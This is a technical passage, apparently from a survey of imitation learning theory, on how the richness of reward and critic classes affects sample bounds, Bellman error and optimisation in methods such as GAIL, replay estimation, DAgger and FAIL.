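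A matching method can also have an error that depends on $\log|\Pi|$, because the adversary only has to distinguish the policies that the learner can choose, and one reward is enough for each pair. For two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, let $A$ be the set of state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits more often than $\pi'$. Among rewards with values in $[0,1]$, the one that is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere gives the largest difference in average reward between the two policies, because it counts every state-action pair that $\pi$ visits more often and none that it visits less often. Statisticians call $A$ a Scheffé set, and the rewards for all pairs of policies in $\Pi$ form the Yatracos class $\mathcal{Y}$. For any two policies in $\Pi$, the IPM over $\mathcal{Y}$ therefore equals the IPM over all functions with values in $[0,1]$.

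Now choose the policy with the smallest empirical match over $\mathcal{Y}$. If $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, the argument of the previous section bounds the population match by twice the uniform deviation of $\mathcal{Y}$. With 1,000 policies there are $1000\times 999/2 = 499{,}500$ pairs, and one reward for each is enough because the IPM uses the absolute value. For rewards in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

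$$U_n(\mathcal{Y})\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\times 499{,}500/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 independent state-action pairs and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.092, compared with 0.043 for a single reward. The chosen policy is therefore within about 0.18 per step of the expert under every reward with values in $[0,1]$. If the state space is large, raw matching over all those rewards gives no useful bound from the same data.

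In Sun and colleagues' example of that failure, $\Pi$ has two members, so the Yatracos class contains only one reward, which distinguishes the perfect imitator from the policy that is always wrong.

The true reward need not lie in the span of $\mathcal{Y}$, so its compatible coefficient may be infinite. This is not a contradiction, because the coefficient must hold for every pair of distributions, while only occupancy measures of policies in $\Pi$ occur here.

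Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, turn this construction into an algorithm called Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning. They allow an expert outside the policy class and prove that, with high probability,

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}\rVert_1+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

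where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The factor of 3 comes from two applications of the triangle inequality. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy in $\Pi$ closest to the expert. The chosen policy fits the demonstrations at least as well as $\pi^*$ does, so, leaving sampling error aside, it is at most twice as far from $\pi^*$ as the expert is. The distance from $\pi^*$ to the expert then adds the third part.

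The tournament needs the occupancy measure of every policy in $\Pi$, so Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. It also compares every pair of policies. A network with a million binary weights can represent up to $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ policies. The logarithm of that number is manageable in a bound, but no computer can list that many policies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use the tournament to show what can be learned from the data and develop other algorithms for practical use.

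Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, apply a similar idea to generative adversarial networks without listing all pairs. For particular families of generators, such as mixtures of Gaussians and certain invertible networks, they design discriminators that are strong only against that family. The IPM over such a discriminator class approximates a much stronger distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, but needs only polynomially many samples. In imitation learning, the generator corresponds to the policy combined with the environment. Designing a discriminator for it would require knowing how the occupancy measure changes with the policy's weights, which is hard for a simulated robot and harder for a real one.

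### How matching copies accidents in the data

Raw matching can do worse than cloning even in a tiny problem. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states and two actions. At the first step the expert always takes the same action, which leads to each state with probability one half. The system then stays in that state for the rest of the episode. The true reward is 1 per step in the first state and 0 in the second.

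Suppose there are 100 steps after the first, 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end in the second state, and the other action always leads to that state. A learner that takes the other action in 10% of episodes matches the 55% exactly, but its expected return is 45, compared with 50 for the expert. Cloning makes no mistake here because the demonstrations show the expert's action in both starting states.

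The learner takes the wrong action because the mismatch adds up over the episode. Taking it in a fraction $p$ of episodes adds at most $2p$ to the total absolute mismatch at the first step, but removes $p$ at each of the $H-1$ later steps until the frequencies agree. The deviation therefore reduces the total mismatch once $H$ is at least 4. Swamy and colleagues' theorem has the same condition and states that, with constant probability, empirical matching has a value gap of order at least $H/\sqrt{n}$ on a problem of this kind. A less rich reward class would not have helped, because even if the class contained only the true reward and its negative, the learner would still match the sampled average of 45.

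The same paper has an example with the opposite result. The expert's action always leads to a random state from a long list, and a few demonstrations cover only some of these states. Cloning has no information about the others, but the matching learner takes the expert's action there too, because that action is likely to lead back to states in the demonstrations.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, also find that matching needs more demonstrations than cloning on some tabular problems and fewer on others. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), a 2022 analysis by Xu and colleagues explains why matching does better when demonstrations are few, but only for environments with a specific structure. So neither method is always better, and the sizes of the reward and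 policy classes are not enough to determine which is better on a given problem.

### Replay estimation

If the expert is deterministic, one demonstration of a state reveals the correct action there. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that conventional distribution matching ignores this information. The paper's Mimic-MD algorithm requires the learner to copy the expert in every demonstrated state, and uses known transition probabilities to work out what happens next.

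Swamy and colleagues extend the idea in a method called replay estimation, which keeps the reward class the same and changes only the estimate of the expert's averages.

1. Split the demonstrations into two parts, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Clone a policy from $D_1$ and decide in which states to trust it. In a small tabular problem, these are the states that $D_1$ contains.
3. Run the cloned policy many times in a simulator. Use each run only up to the first state where the policy is not trustworthy.
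4. Estimate the rest of the expert's behaviour from $D_2$, and match the combined estimate in the usual way.

For a reward $f$, the combined estimate is

$$\hat E(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H} f_t(s_t,a_t)\,P_t\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{D_2}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H} f_t(s_t,a_t)\,(1-P_t)\Big].$$

The weight $P_t$ is 1 if every state up to step $t$ is trusted, and 0 otherwise. It has to depend on the whole history because a run represents the expert's behaviour only if the cloned policy has agreed with the expert from the start. In larger problems the weights can take values between 0 and 1. In the two-state example, the simulator runs bring the estimated frequency close to one half, which removes the reason for taking the wrong action.

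With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, the probability that a new expert trajectory at some step visits a state missing from $D_1$ at that step is of order $|\mathcal{S}|H/n$. Sampling noise from $D_2$ affects only this fraction of trajectories, so the deviation at each step falls from $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/n}$ to about $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|/n}\cdot\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|H/n}$. Over $H$ steps, this gives the improved rate of $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/n$, which matches the bound for Mimic-MD up to logarithmic factors.

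The table compares the orders of the bounds for 10 states and 100 steps, without constants or logarithms. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so the largest possible gap is 100.

| Demonstrations | Cloning, $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^2/n$ | Raw matching, $H\sqrt{\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert/n}$ | Replay estimation, $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert H^{3/2}/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
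| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The factor $H^2$ for cloning is consistent with Foster and colleagues' bound, because these tabular policies can act differently at each step, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, and the total reward contributes another factor of $H$. Training both a cloned and a matching policy and keeping the better one doesn't reach the replay rate either. Swamy and colleagues show this with a problem that is equally likely to be hard for cloning or hard for matching.

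Replay estimation needs an accurate simulator and states in which the learner can reliably infer the expert's action. For policies linear in $d$ features, Swamy and colleagues obtain a rate of order $H^{3/2}d^{5/4}/n$ under further assumptions. For neural networks, the error depends on how well the cloned policy generalises.

Zhou and colleagues report a $1/n$ rate that doesn't require a deterministic expert. It isn't comparable with the rates in the table because it applies to an objective with two added penalties, a quadratic one on the rewards and another for departing from a reference policy. As in the earlier linear example, a quadratic penalty makes the adversary's best value proportional to the square of the difference in averages, so a difference of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ contributes only order $1/n$ to the objective. Zhou and colleagues note that their result does not contradict the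 lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

### Where a limited reward class still helps

Cloning's good rates depend on learning the expert's whole trajectory distribution, which can be impossible when actions are continuous. Suppose a deterministic expert sets a steering angle, and the learned policy is always 0.001 degrees off. The two policies never produce the same trajectory, so their squared Hellinger distance is 2, the maximum. The bound of $4R$ times that distance is then $8R$, which is too large to be informative.

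In such cases, the IPM over a limited reward class can still be informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the earlier bound of twice the uniform deviation to objectives with an entropy bonus, which adds a further term. For linear rewards whose weight vector has length at most 1, and total features per episode of length at most 1, the bound without an entropy bonus is

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{4\log(2/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

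where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of the expert's feature totals from one episode to the next. With 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 0.20 if the variances add up to 1, and to 0.064 if they add up to 0.04. The expert's steering may be an arbitrarily complicated function of its camera images, provided that the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the expert's policy or comes close to it under the IPM.

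Interaction with the environment also matters. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) that the errors of some offline methods grow exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. The result applies to methods that ignore the dynamics and return smooth policies with a fixed amount of randomness. If an error grows by 10% per step, one millimetre becomes nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. A matching learner runs its policy and loses reward wherever the drift affects a candidate reward, so the bound above has no such exponential factor.

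Foster and colleagues also show that copying the expert's distribution can be much harder than earning its return. In their two-step problems, the expert's first action follows a very complicated random pattern. Any offline learner that must return a policy from $\Pi$ needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $\log|\Pi|$. A learner that can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches needs only a few episodes, because it can correct a bad first action at the second step. Adversarial imitation learners cannot query the expert this way, so the result does not prove that matching would succeed on these problems.

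Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour advise choosing a method based on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. They prefer the reward-based method when a low-dimensional reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy has a simple form and no reward in the class explains it.

### When richness must cost demonstrations

In some problems, no estimator can avoid needing the many demonstrations that a rich reward class requires. Suppose a task lasts one step and starts in one of a million equally likely states, each with two actions. The expert's action in each state is fixed but follows no pattern across states, and $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy. If the true reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 otherwise, any method can only guess in the states that no demonstration covers. The expected gap after $n$ demonstrations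 is about $\tfrac12 e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$. It is still 0.45 after 100,000 demonstrations, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1.6 million.

Now suppose the owner cares only about how often the learner takes the first action. The reward class then has to contain only one function and its negative, and 1,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most 0.086 with 95% confidence. This is less than a thousandth of the number of demonstrations required before, and the only change is a smaller set of possible true rewards. The states, expert and policy class are the same.

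A rich reward class requires more demonstrations only if the policy class is rich too. Suppose that $\Pi$ is finite and contains the expert's policy, and that the learner can compute every occupancy measure. For each pair of policies in $\Pi$, the learner can keep just one reward from $\mathcal{R}$, chosen so that their expected rewards differ most. The reduced class has at most $|\Pi|^2/2$ members and gives the same IPM between any two policies in $\Pi$. It is a subset of $\mathcal{R}$, so its uniform deviation is no larger than that of $\mathcal{R}$. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 independent state-action pairs and rewards in $[-1,1]$, the reduced class's deviation is at most 0.183 with 95% confidence, however many rewards $\mathcal{R}$ contains.

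Under these assumptions, the smaller of the two capacities limits the number of demonstrations needed, so enriching the reward class eventually stops increasing that number. The assumption that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy is not always necessary. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) guarantees a policy that performs arbitrarily close to the expert without it, but assumes that the action values of certain policies (the expected returns after each action) are linear in features that the learner knows.

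GAIL in its usual form has none of these advantages. Its policy class is a large network, it does not restrict the reward class to rewards that separate the available policies, and it compares the learner with the raw demonstrations. Its guarantee therefore still depends on the uniform deviation over the discriminator's class, and a richer discriminator needs more demonstrations to keep that guarantee equally tight.

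## When the adversary must represent value functions

So far the adversary's functions have been candidate rewards, and the learner has compared its average reward with the expert's over whole episodes. Some methods instead compare actions one state at a time, or match the expert one time step at a time. A reward alone leaves out the later consequences of an action, so the adversary in these methods, usually called the critic, must represent value functions.

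The action value $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $t$ onwards if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. The state value $V_t^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity when $\pi$ also chooses the action at step $t$. Both depend on the reward, the environment and the policy. In this section, episodes last $T$ steps and rewards are not discounted.

### A two-step example

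A robot drives to one of two shelves and then takes a parcel. The left shelf holds only an intact red parcel. The right shelf holds an intact blue parcel and a broken red one. The reward is 1 for taking an intact parcel and 0 otherwise. The expert always goes left, but at the right shelf it would take the blue parcel. The learner goes right in 20% of episodes and always takes the broken parcel there, so its value gap is 0.2.

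There are three ways to find this gap, and they locate it at different steps.

| What the learner compares | Function used | Difference at step 1 | Difference at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episodes | The reward | 0 | 0.2 |
| Actions in the states the expert visits | The learner's action values | 0.2 | 0 |
| Actions in the states the learner visits | The expert's action values | 0 | 0.2 |

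In the second row, driving right has an action value of 0 because this learner will then take the broken parcel. In the third row, driving right is as good as driving left because the expert would take the blue parcel, so the whole loss appears at the right shelf. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, guarantees that both sums equal the value gap:

$$V_r(\pi_E)-V_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(s_t)}Q_t^{\pi}(s_t,a)\Big]$$
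$$=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(s_t)}Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t,a)-Q_t^{\pi_E}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A critic that had only the reward and compared actions in the expert's states would find no difference between them, because driving gives no reward in either direction and the expert never reaches the right shelf.

One reward can also generate many value functions. If the learner takes the blue parcel with probability $p$, its action value for driving right is $p$, so each $p$ gives a different value function.

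### Three kinds of matching

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues classify imitation algorithms by these three comparisons. GAIL matches rewards. Behavioural cloning matches value functions on expert states, and so does ValueDICE, an adversarial method that trains only on demonstrations. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached, matches value functions on learner states.

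| Matching | Runs in the environment? | Queries to the expert? | Range of the functions | Upper bound on the gap | Lower bound, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Yes | No | $[-1,1]$ | $O(\epsilon T)$ | $\Omega(\epsilon T)$ |
| Value functions, expert states | No | No | $[-T,T]$ | $O(\epsilon T^2)$ | $\Omega(\epsilon T^2)$ |
| Value functions, learner states | Yes | Yes | $[-\bar Q,\bar Q]$ | $O(\epsilon HT)$ | $\Omega(\epsilon T)$ |

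Here $\bar Q$ is the expert's largest absolute action value, and $H$ is a constant explained below. The bounds assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy and that the critic's class contains the relevant reward or value functions and their negatives.

The error $\epsilon$ is the accuracy with which the learner solves the game, relative to the largest possible payoff. Swamy and colleagues average the payoff over the $T$ steps and divide rewards by 2 and value functions by $2T$ to put them on a common scale. For value functions on expert states, the bound's two factors of $T$ come from undoing this division and summing over steps. If $\epsilon$ were measured with the original value functions, the bound would be linear in $T$, but a given accuracy would be harder to reach.

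Their lower bound for expert states uses the cliff from the first section. Suppose $T=100$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, and the learner steps off the edge with probability $\epsilon T=0.1$ at the first step. The disagreement averaged over the 100 steps of an expert episode is only 0.001. But after a fall the learner loses about 1 at every remaining step, so its expected loss is about 10. With the same $\epsilon$, the reward-matching bound is of order 0.1.

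### Recoverability

The constant $H$ measures how much a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. A problem is $H$-recoverable if

$$\big|f(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_E(s)}f(s,a')\big|<H$$

for every state, every action and every function $f$ in the class of expert action values. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $H$ is small and matching on learner states has a bound that grows linearly with $T$. At the cliff, nobody can climb back up, so $H$ is of order $T$ and the bound is quadratic.

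Swamy and colleagues stress that recoverability depends on the functions as well as on the expert. If the only candidate reward is a penalty of 1 for stepping off, the mistake lowers the return by 1 and $H$ is about 1. Adding a candidate that penalises every step spent at the bottom raises $H$ to about $T$. Adding candidate rewards can never lower the smallest valid $H$, because the condition must hold for all of them.

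Imitation remains hard when mistakes are permanent, even with access to the expert. In another of their examples, the learner leaves a good state with probability 0.001 per step, can never return, and loses 1 for each later step. Its average total loss is about 4.8 over 100 steps and 18.6 over 200, nearly four times as much. To keep the average loss per step constant as $T$ grows, the learner must reduce its error rate in proportion to $1/T$.

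A small, well-chosen class can help with matching on learner states. Swamy and colleagues simulate a drone that learns to fly through a forest from an expert who swerves both left and right around trees. DAgger with a squared-error loss learns the average of the two directions and flies into the first tree. Their algorithm DAeQuIL uses a critic built on two hand-chosen quantities, a warning of an imminent crash and the size of the change in heading, so it ignores the direction of the swerve, which doesn't matter for the task. Over ten trials, its drone got much further into the forest than DAgger's. However, DAgger also used a different loss, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the critic's class.

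### Which value functions the class must contain

Matching on expert states needs the learner's value function, and the learner's policy changes throughout training. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* therefore assumes that the critic's class contains the action values of every policy. The number of demonstrations in its guarantee is of order

$$\frac{\log\mathcal{N}_\epsilon(\mathcal{Q})}{(1-\gamma)^8\epsilon^4}$$

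for a general class $\mathcal{Q}$, and $d/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ for action values linear in $d$ known features, where $\epsilon$ is now the allowed value gap. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=5$, the general expression is about $1.6\times10^{13}$ times the logarithm of the covering number, and the linear one is $4\times10^6\,d$. These numbers are far too large to plan an experiment with. But the assumption has a convenient property, which is that adding functions to the class cannot violate it. A larger class only needs more data.

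Matching on learner states needs only the expert's value function. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this matching into an algorithm, OVI, which learns the policy one step at a time and queries the expert in the states it reaches. If the class $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the expert's action values, the number of queries is of order $T^5Q_{\max}^4\log|\mathcal{Q}|/\epsilon^4$, up to other logarithmic factors, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. For $T=10$ steps, $Q_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is a billion times $\log|\mathcal{Q}|$. In the paper's experiments, OVI needed only ten rounds of queries to beat both DAgger and the algorithm from *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*. Its margin was widest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

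Viano and colleagues also prove that the queries are necessary. If the class is only guaranteed to contain the expert's value function, any method that uses only fixed demonstrations needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. They also show that a class containing the true reward is not sufficient in general when a task has more than one step. This is compatible with the earlier guarantee for reward classes, because that guarantee assumes a small IPM and does not count the work needed to reach one.

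### One game per time step

Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL), an algorithm by Sun and colleagues, learns from demonstrations that contain the expert's observations but not its actions. It trains a separate policy $\pi_h$ for each time step $h$, with a separate critic class $\mathcal{F}_h$ of functions of the observation. With $K$ possible actions, it proceeds as follows.

1. Run the policies already learned for steps 1 to $h-1$, take a uniformly random action at step $h$, and record the next observation. Repeat this $N$ times.
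2. Take the expert's observations at step $h+1$ from the demonstrations.
3. For the current candidate policy $\pi$, find the function $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_{h+1}$ with the largest value of $\frac1N\sum_i K\pi(a_i\mid x_i)f(x_i')-\frac1N\sum_i f(\tilde x_i)$. Here $x_i'$ follows action $a_i$ in $x_i$, and $\tilde x_i$ comes from the expert. The weight $K\pi(a_i\mid x_i)$ corrects for the random choice of action.
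4. Update the policy against all the functions found so far, and return to step 3. After enough rounds, keep the policy with the smallest worst-case difference as $\pi_h$, and go on to the next time step.

The critic must represent value functions because the reward may come only at the end. At the parcel robot's first step, both shelves have a reward of 0, so the reward at that step doesn't distinguish them. Sun and colleagues assume that $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the expert's state value function and that the policy class contains the expert's policy at each step.

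Swamy and colleagues put FAIL in a fourth, mixed category because it compares distributions of observations, as reward matching does, but with value functions. They find that this combination does not improve the bound, which is still of order $\epsilon T^2$. FAIL's advantage is that it can work without the expert's actions.

### The inherent Bellman error

FAIL never revises earlier policies, so each game starts from any mismatch that the previous games left behind. Let $\Delta_h$ be the IPM over $\mathcal{F}_h$ between the learner's and the expert's observations at step $h$. To see how $\Delta_h$ affects the next step, define the backup of a function $g$ as its expected value one step later if the expert acts:

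$$(\Gamma_h g)(x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(x),\,x'\sim P(x,a)}[g(x')].$$

Suppose the learner now copies the expert exactly at step $h$. Its difference from the expert under $g$ at step $h+1$ then equals the difference under $\Gamma_hg$ at step $h$. If $\Gamma_hg$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}_h$, this is at most $\Delta_h$. If $\mathcal{F}_h$ only contains a function within $e$ of the backup, it can be as large as $\Delta_h+2e$. The inherent Bellman error is the worst such $e$ over all steps and functions:

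$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{be}}=\max_h\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{F}_{h+1}}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}_h}\ \sup_x\big|f(x)-(\Gamma_hg)(x)\big|.$$

The policy that FAIL chooses does at least as well in the game as copying the expert, up to an optimisation and sampling error of order $\epsilon$. Therefore $\Delta_{h+1}\le\Delta_h+2\epsilon_{\mathrm{be}}+O(\epsilon)$. Adding the errors over the steps, Sun and colleagues conclude that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the value gap is at most of order

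$$T^2\epsilon_{\mathrm{be}}'+T^2\epsilon,\qquad\text{using}\quad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{TK}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\ \text{trajectories.}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the sizes of the largest policy and critic classes at any step. The error $\epsilon_{\mathrm{be}}'$ averages over the observations of learner and expert instead of taking the worst case, so it is never larger than $\epsilon_{\mathrm{be}}$. As before, the amount of data needed depends on the size of the critic class only through its logarithm. More data can make $\epsilon$ as small as we like, but does not affect the Bellman term.

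The bound can be tighter if the only reward comes at the last step, as in Sun and colleagues' formal setup. The reward then belongs to the last critic class, so the value gap is at most $\Delta_T$, which grows only linearly in $T$. With $T=50$, a Bellman error of 0.001 and no other error, the linear bound is about 0.1, while the quadratic expression is 2.5, which is uninformative when the reward is at most 1.

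### When the Bellman error vanishes

Sun and colleagues give two kinds of problem in which a restricted class has no Bellman error. One requires the environment and the expert's policy to vary smoothly with the observation, with Lipschitz constants $L_P$ and $L_\pi$. From two nearby observations, the expert then takes similar actions with similar results, so the backup of any function with values in $[-1,1]$ has Lipschitz constant at most $L=L_P+L_\pi$. The class of all functions with that constant and that range therefore contains all its backups. If the reward is equally smooth, FAIL reaches a gap of order $T^2\epsilon$ with

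$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{TK(KL)^d}{\epsilon^{2+d}}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta\epsilon}\right)$$

trajectories, where $d$ is the covering dimension of the observations. Apart from the logarithm, halving $\epsilon$ takes 32 times as many trajectories for $d=3$ and 4,096 times as many for $d=10$.

In the other kind of problem, the designer can sort observations into $S$ groups so that observations in the same group have the same reward, expert behaviour and probabilities of moving to each group. If a function is constant on each group, so is its backup. The class of such functions has Rademacher complexity of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, regardless of the number of distinct observations.

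A designer with a set of candidate models of the environment can also build a closed class by adding the backups under every model and candidate policy. The logarithm of the class's size stays manageable, but Sun and colleagues note that a direct implementation takes time exponential in the number of steps.

If the expert is available during training, the Bellman term disappears without any condition on backups. At each step, the expert takes over for one action from an observation the learner has reached. The learner and expert then start each game from the same distribution, so no mismatch carries over from earlier steps. The value gap is at most $T\epsilon$ for any finite critic class that contains the expert's value functions.

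### Experiments with FAIL

Sun and colleagues compared FAIL with a version of GAIL whose discriminator did not receive actions. They used simulated control tasks with 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations and one million training samples, and averaged the results over ten random trials. FAIL did better with every number of demonstrations on Reacher, a 50-step arm task with a reward at every step. GAIL did better in some settings on Swimmer, which has 100 steps. FAIL's advantage was clearest on two 50-step tasks that reward only success, a version of Reacher and a robot-arm task called FetchReach.

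Their explanation is that FAIL matches the expert at each time step, including the last, while this version of GAIL matches only the average distribution over the episode and loses the order of events. That seems plausible, but the experiments provide little evidence about the effect of the critic's richness. FAIL used a kernel class throughout, the comparison also changed the policy and the training procedure, and nobody measured the Bellman error.

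### Adding a function can make the learner worse

Sun and colleagues write that increasing the capacity of the critic's class "intuitively" reduces the inherent Bellman error. This is correct at step $h$ if only $\mathcal{F}_h$ grows, because the minimum then includes more approximations. But $\mathcal{F}_{h-1}$ must approximate the backups of the functions in $\mathcal{F}_h$, so adding functions to $\mathcal{F}_h$ can increase the error at step $h-1$.

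The parcel robot example shows that this can cause a real loss, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The observations are the start, the shelf and the parcel in hand. The expert's value is 1 at the start and at both shelves, since the expert would take an intact parcel at either shelf. With the parcel in hand, the value is 1 if the parcel is intact and 0 if it is broken.

Let each critic class contain only this value function and its negative. Every backup is then in the class, so the Bellman error is 0. The critic can't distinguish the shelves, so suppose the learner always goes right. In the next game, the learner takes the blue parcel and matches the expert's value of 1.

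Suppose the last class also contains a function that is 1 for a red parcel and 0 for a blue one, together with its negative. The expert always brings a red parcel. The learner's first policy is already fixed, so the learner is still at the right shelf, where the only red parcel is broken. If it takes that parcel with probability $q$, it falls short of the expert by $q$ on the value function and by $1-q$ on the colour function. The larger shortfall is smallest at $q=0.5$, so FAIL chooses that policy, and the learner's expected reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

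The backup of the colour function is 1 at the left shelf and 0 at the right. The closest function in the shelf class is the constant 1, which is wrong by 1 at the right shelf, so the inherent Bellman error rises from 0 to 1. Adding this backup and its negative to the shelf class returns the error to 0. The critic can then distinguish the shelves, and the learner goes left and takes the intact red parcel.

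The problem comes from fixing the first policy before playing the second game. Matching rewards over whole episodes would avoid it, because the learner could still change its choice of shelf, and going left matches the expert on both functions. With whole-episode matching, unlimited data, exact optimisation and a realisable policy class, extra candidates cannot produce a value gap if the adversary's class contains the true reward. Querying the expert would also help, because the expert would take the blue parcel at the right-hand shelf and the learner could copy that choice.

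Reinforcement learning theory has the same difficulty with Bellman completeness, the condition that a class contains the backups of all its members. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding a single function to the class can break this condition, even though one would not expect the addition to make learning much harder. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one can rarely verify the condition in advance. Viano and colleagues remark that a more expressive class is not enough to satisfy such conditions. The class of all bounded functions is an exception because it contains every bounded backup, but Sun and colleagues show that comparing samples can fail completely with this class.

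## What a richer class costs in optimisation and interaction

The guarantees so far hold only if training gets close to the smallest empirical match, and they cover only the number of demonstrations needed. Getting close also takes computation and interaction with the environment. The adversary has to find the worst candidate reward, the learner has to improve its policy while that reward keeps changing, and in an unknown environment the learner also has to find out what its actions do. A richer reward class does not always make these tasks harder.

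### Finding the worst candidate

Suppose the adversary has $n$ expert pairs $x_i$ and $n$ learner pairs $y_j$. For the unit ball of a kernel $k$, the worst reward has a closed form, up to a positive factor that sets its norm to 1:

$$r(z)\ \propto\ \frac1n\sum_{i} k(z,x_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j} k(z,y_j).$$

With $n=1000$, computing the factor requires up to 4 million similarity evaluations. With 512 explicit features instead of a kernel, the adversary averages only about a million feature values.

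For 1-Lipschitz rewards, the adversary solves the linear programme mentioned earlier. With $n=1000$, the unknowns are the reward's values at 2,000 data points, and there are about 4 million constraints on the differences between them. The solution is a global maximum, and the formula $r(z)=\min_i\,[r(z_i)+\mathrm{dist}(z,z_i)]$ extends the reward to states the learner has not reached yet.

Neural networks offer no such shortcut, so the adversary trains the weights by gradient ascent and may stop far below the maximum. Suppose the expert always drives at position 0.9 and the learner at 0.1, and the reward is a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,x-b)$, with an adjustable threshold $b$. Any threshold up to 0.1 gives the maximum reward difference, 0.8. If training starts at $b=1.2$, the neuron outputs 0 at both positions and small changes in $b$ don't alter that, so the gradient is 0 and $b$ never changes.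 A network with many neurons is unlikely to fail this completely, but it can still get stuck at a poor reward.

The guarantee depends on the maximum gap between learner and expert over the reward class, but gradient ascent gives only a lower bound on that maximum. A small measured gap can therefore mean either that the learner has matched the expert or that the adversary stopped too early.

| Reward class | Method | Work for 1,000 expert and 1,000 learner pairs | Global maximum? |
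|---|---|---|---|
| A million unrelated rewards | Try each one | 2 billion reward values | Yes |
| Linear in 512 features, Euclidean limit | Average the features | 1 million feature values | Yes |
| Kernel ball | Closed form | Up to 4 million similarities | Yes |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | Linear programme | 2,000 unknowns, 4 million constraints | Yes |
| ReLU networks with a million weights | Gradient ascent | At least 2 billion multiplications per full step, unknown number of steps | Not guaranteed |
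| All functions with values in $[-1,1]$ | Compare visit counts | 2,000 counts | Yes |

The richest class in the table takes the least computation, because its worst-case reward is $+1$ wherever the expert's sample has more visits than the learner's and $-1$ elsewhere. This reward also memorises the sample, so the saving is of little use when demonstrations are scarce. The million unrelated rewards, by contrast, require a number of demonstrations that depends on the logarithm of a million, but the adversary has to check every reward.

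### A policy that follows a moving reward

Even when the worst reward is easy to find, the learner and adversary may never converge. Suppose a task has one state, and the expert goes left with some fixed probability. Let $x$ be the learner's probability of going left minus the expert's, and let the adversary assign a reward of $\theta$ for going left. The expert's advantage is then $-\theta x$. If both players follow their gradients in small steps, the adversary changes $\theta$ at the rate $-x$ and the learner changes $x$ at the rate $\theta$. These equations also describe small swings of a frictionless pendulum, so the learner's policy oscillates around the expert's forever.

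A quadratic penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\theta^2$ on the reward damps the oscillation, because the adversary then changes $\theta$ at the rate $-x-\mu\theta$. With $\mu=0.3$, each swing is only about 39% as large as the one a cycle earlier. The reward class in this example has a single feature, so richness does not cause the oscillation.

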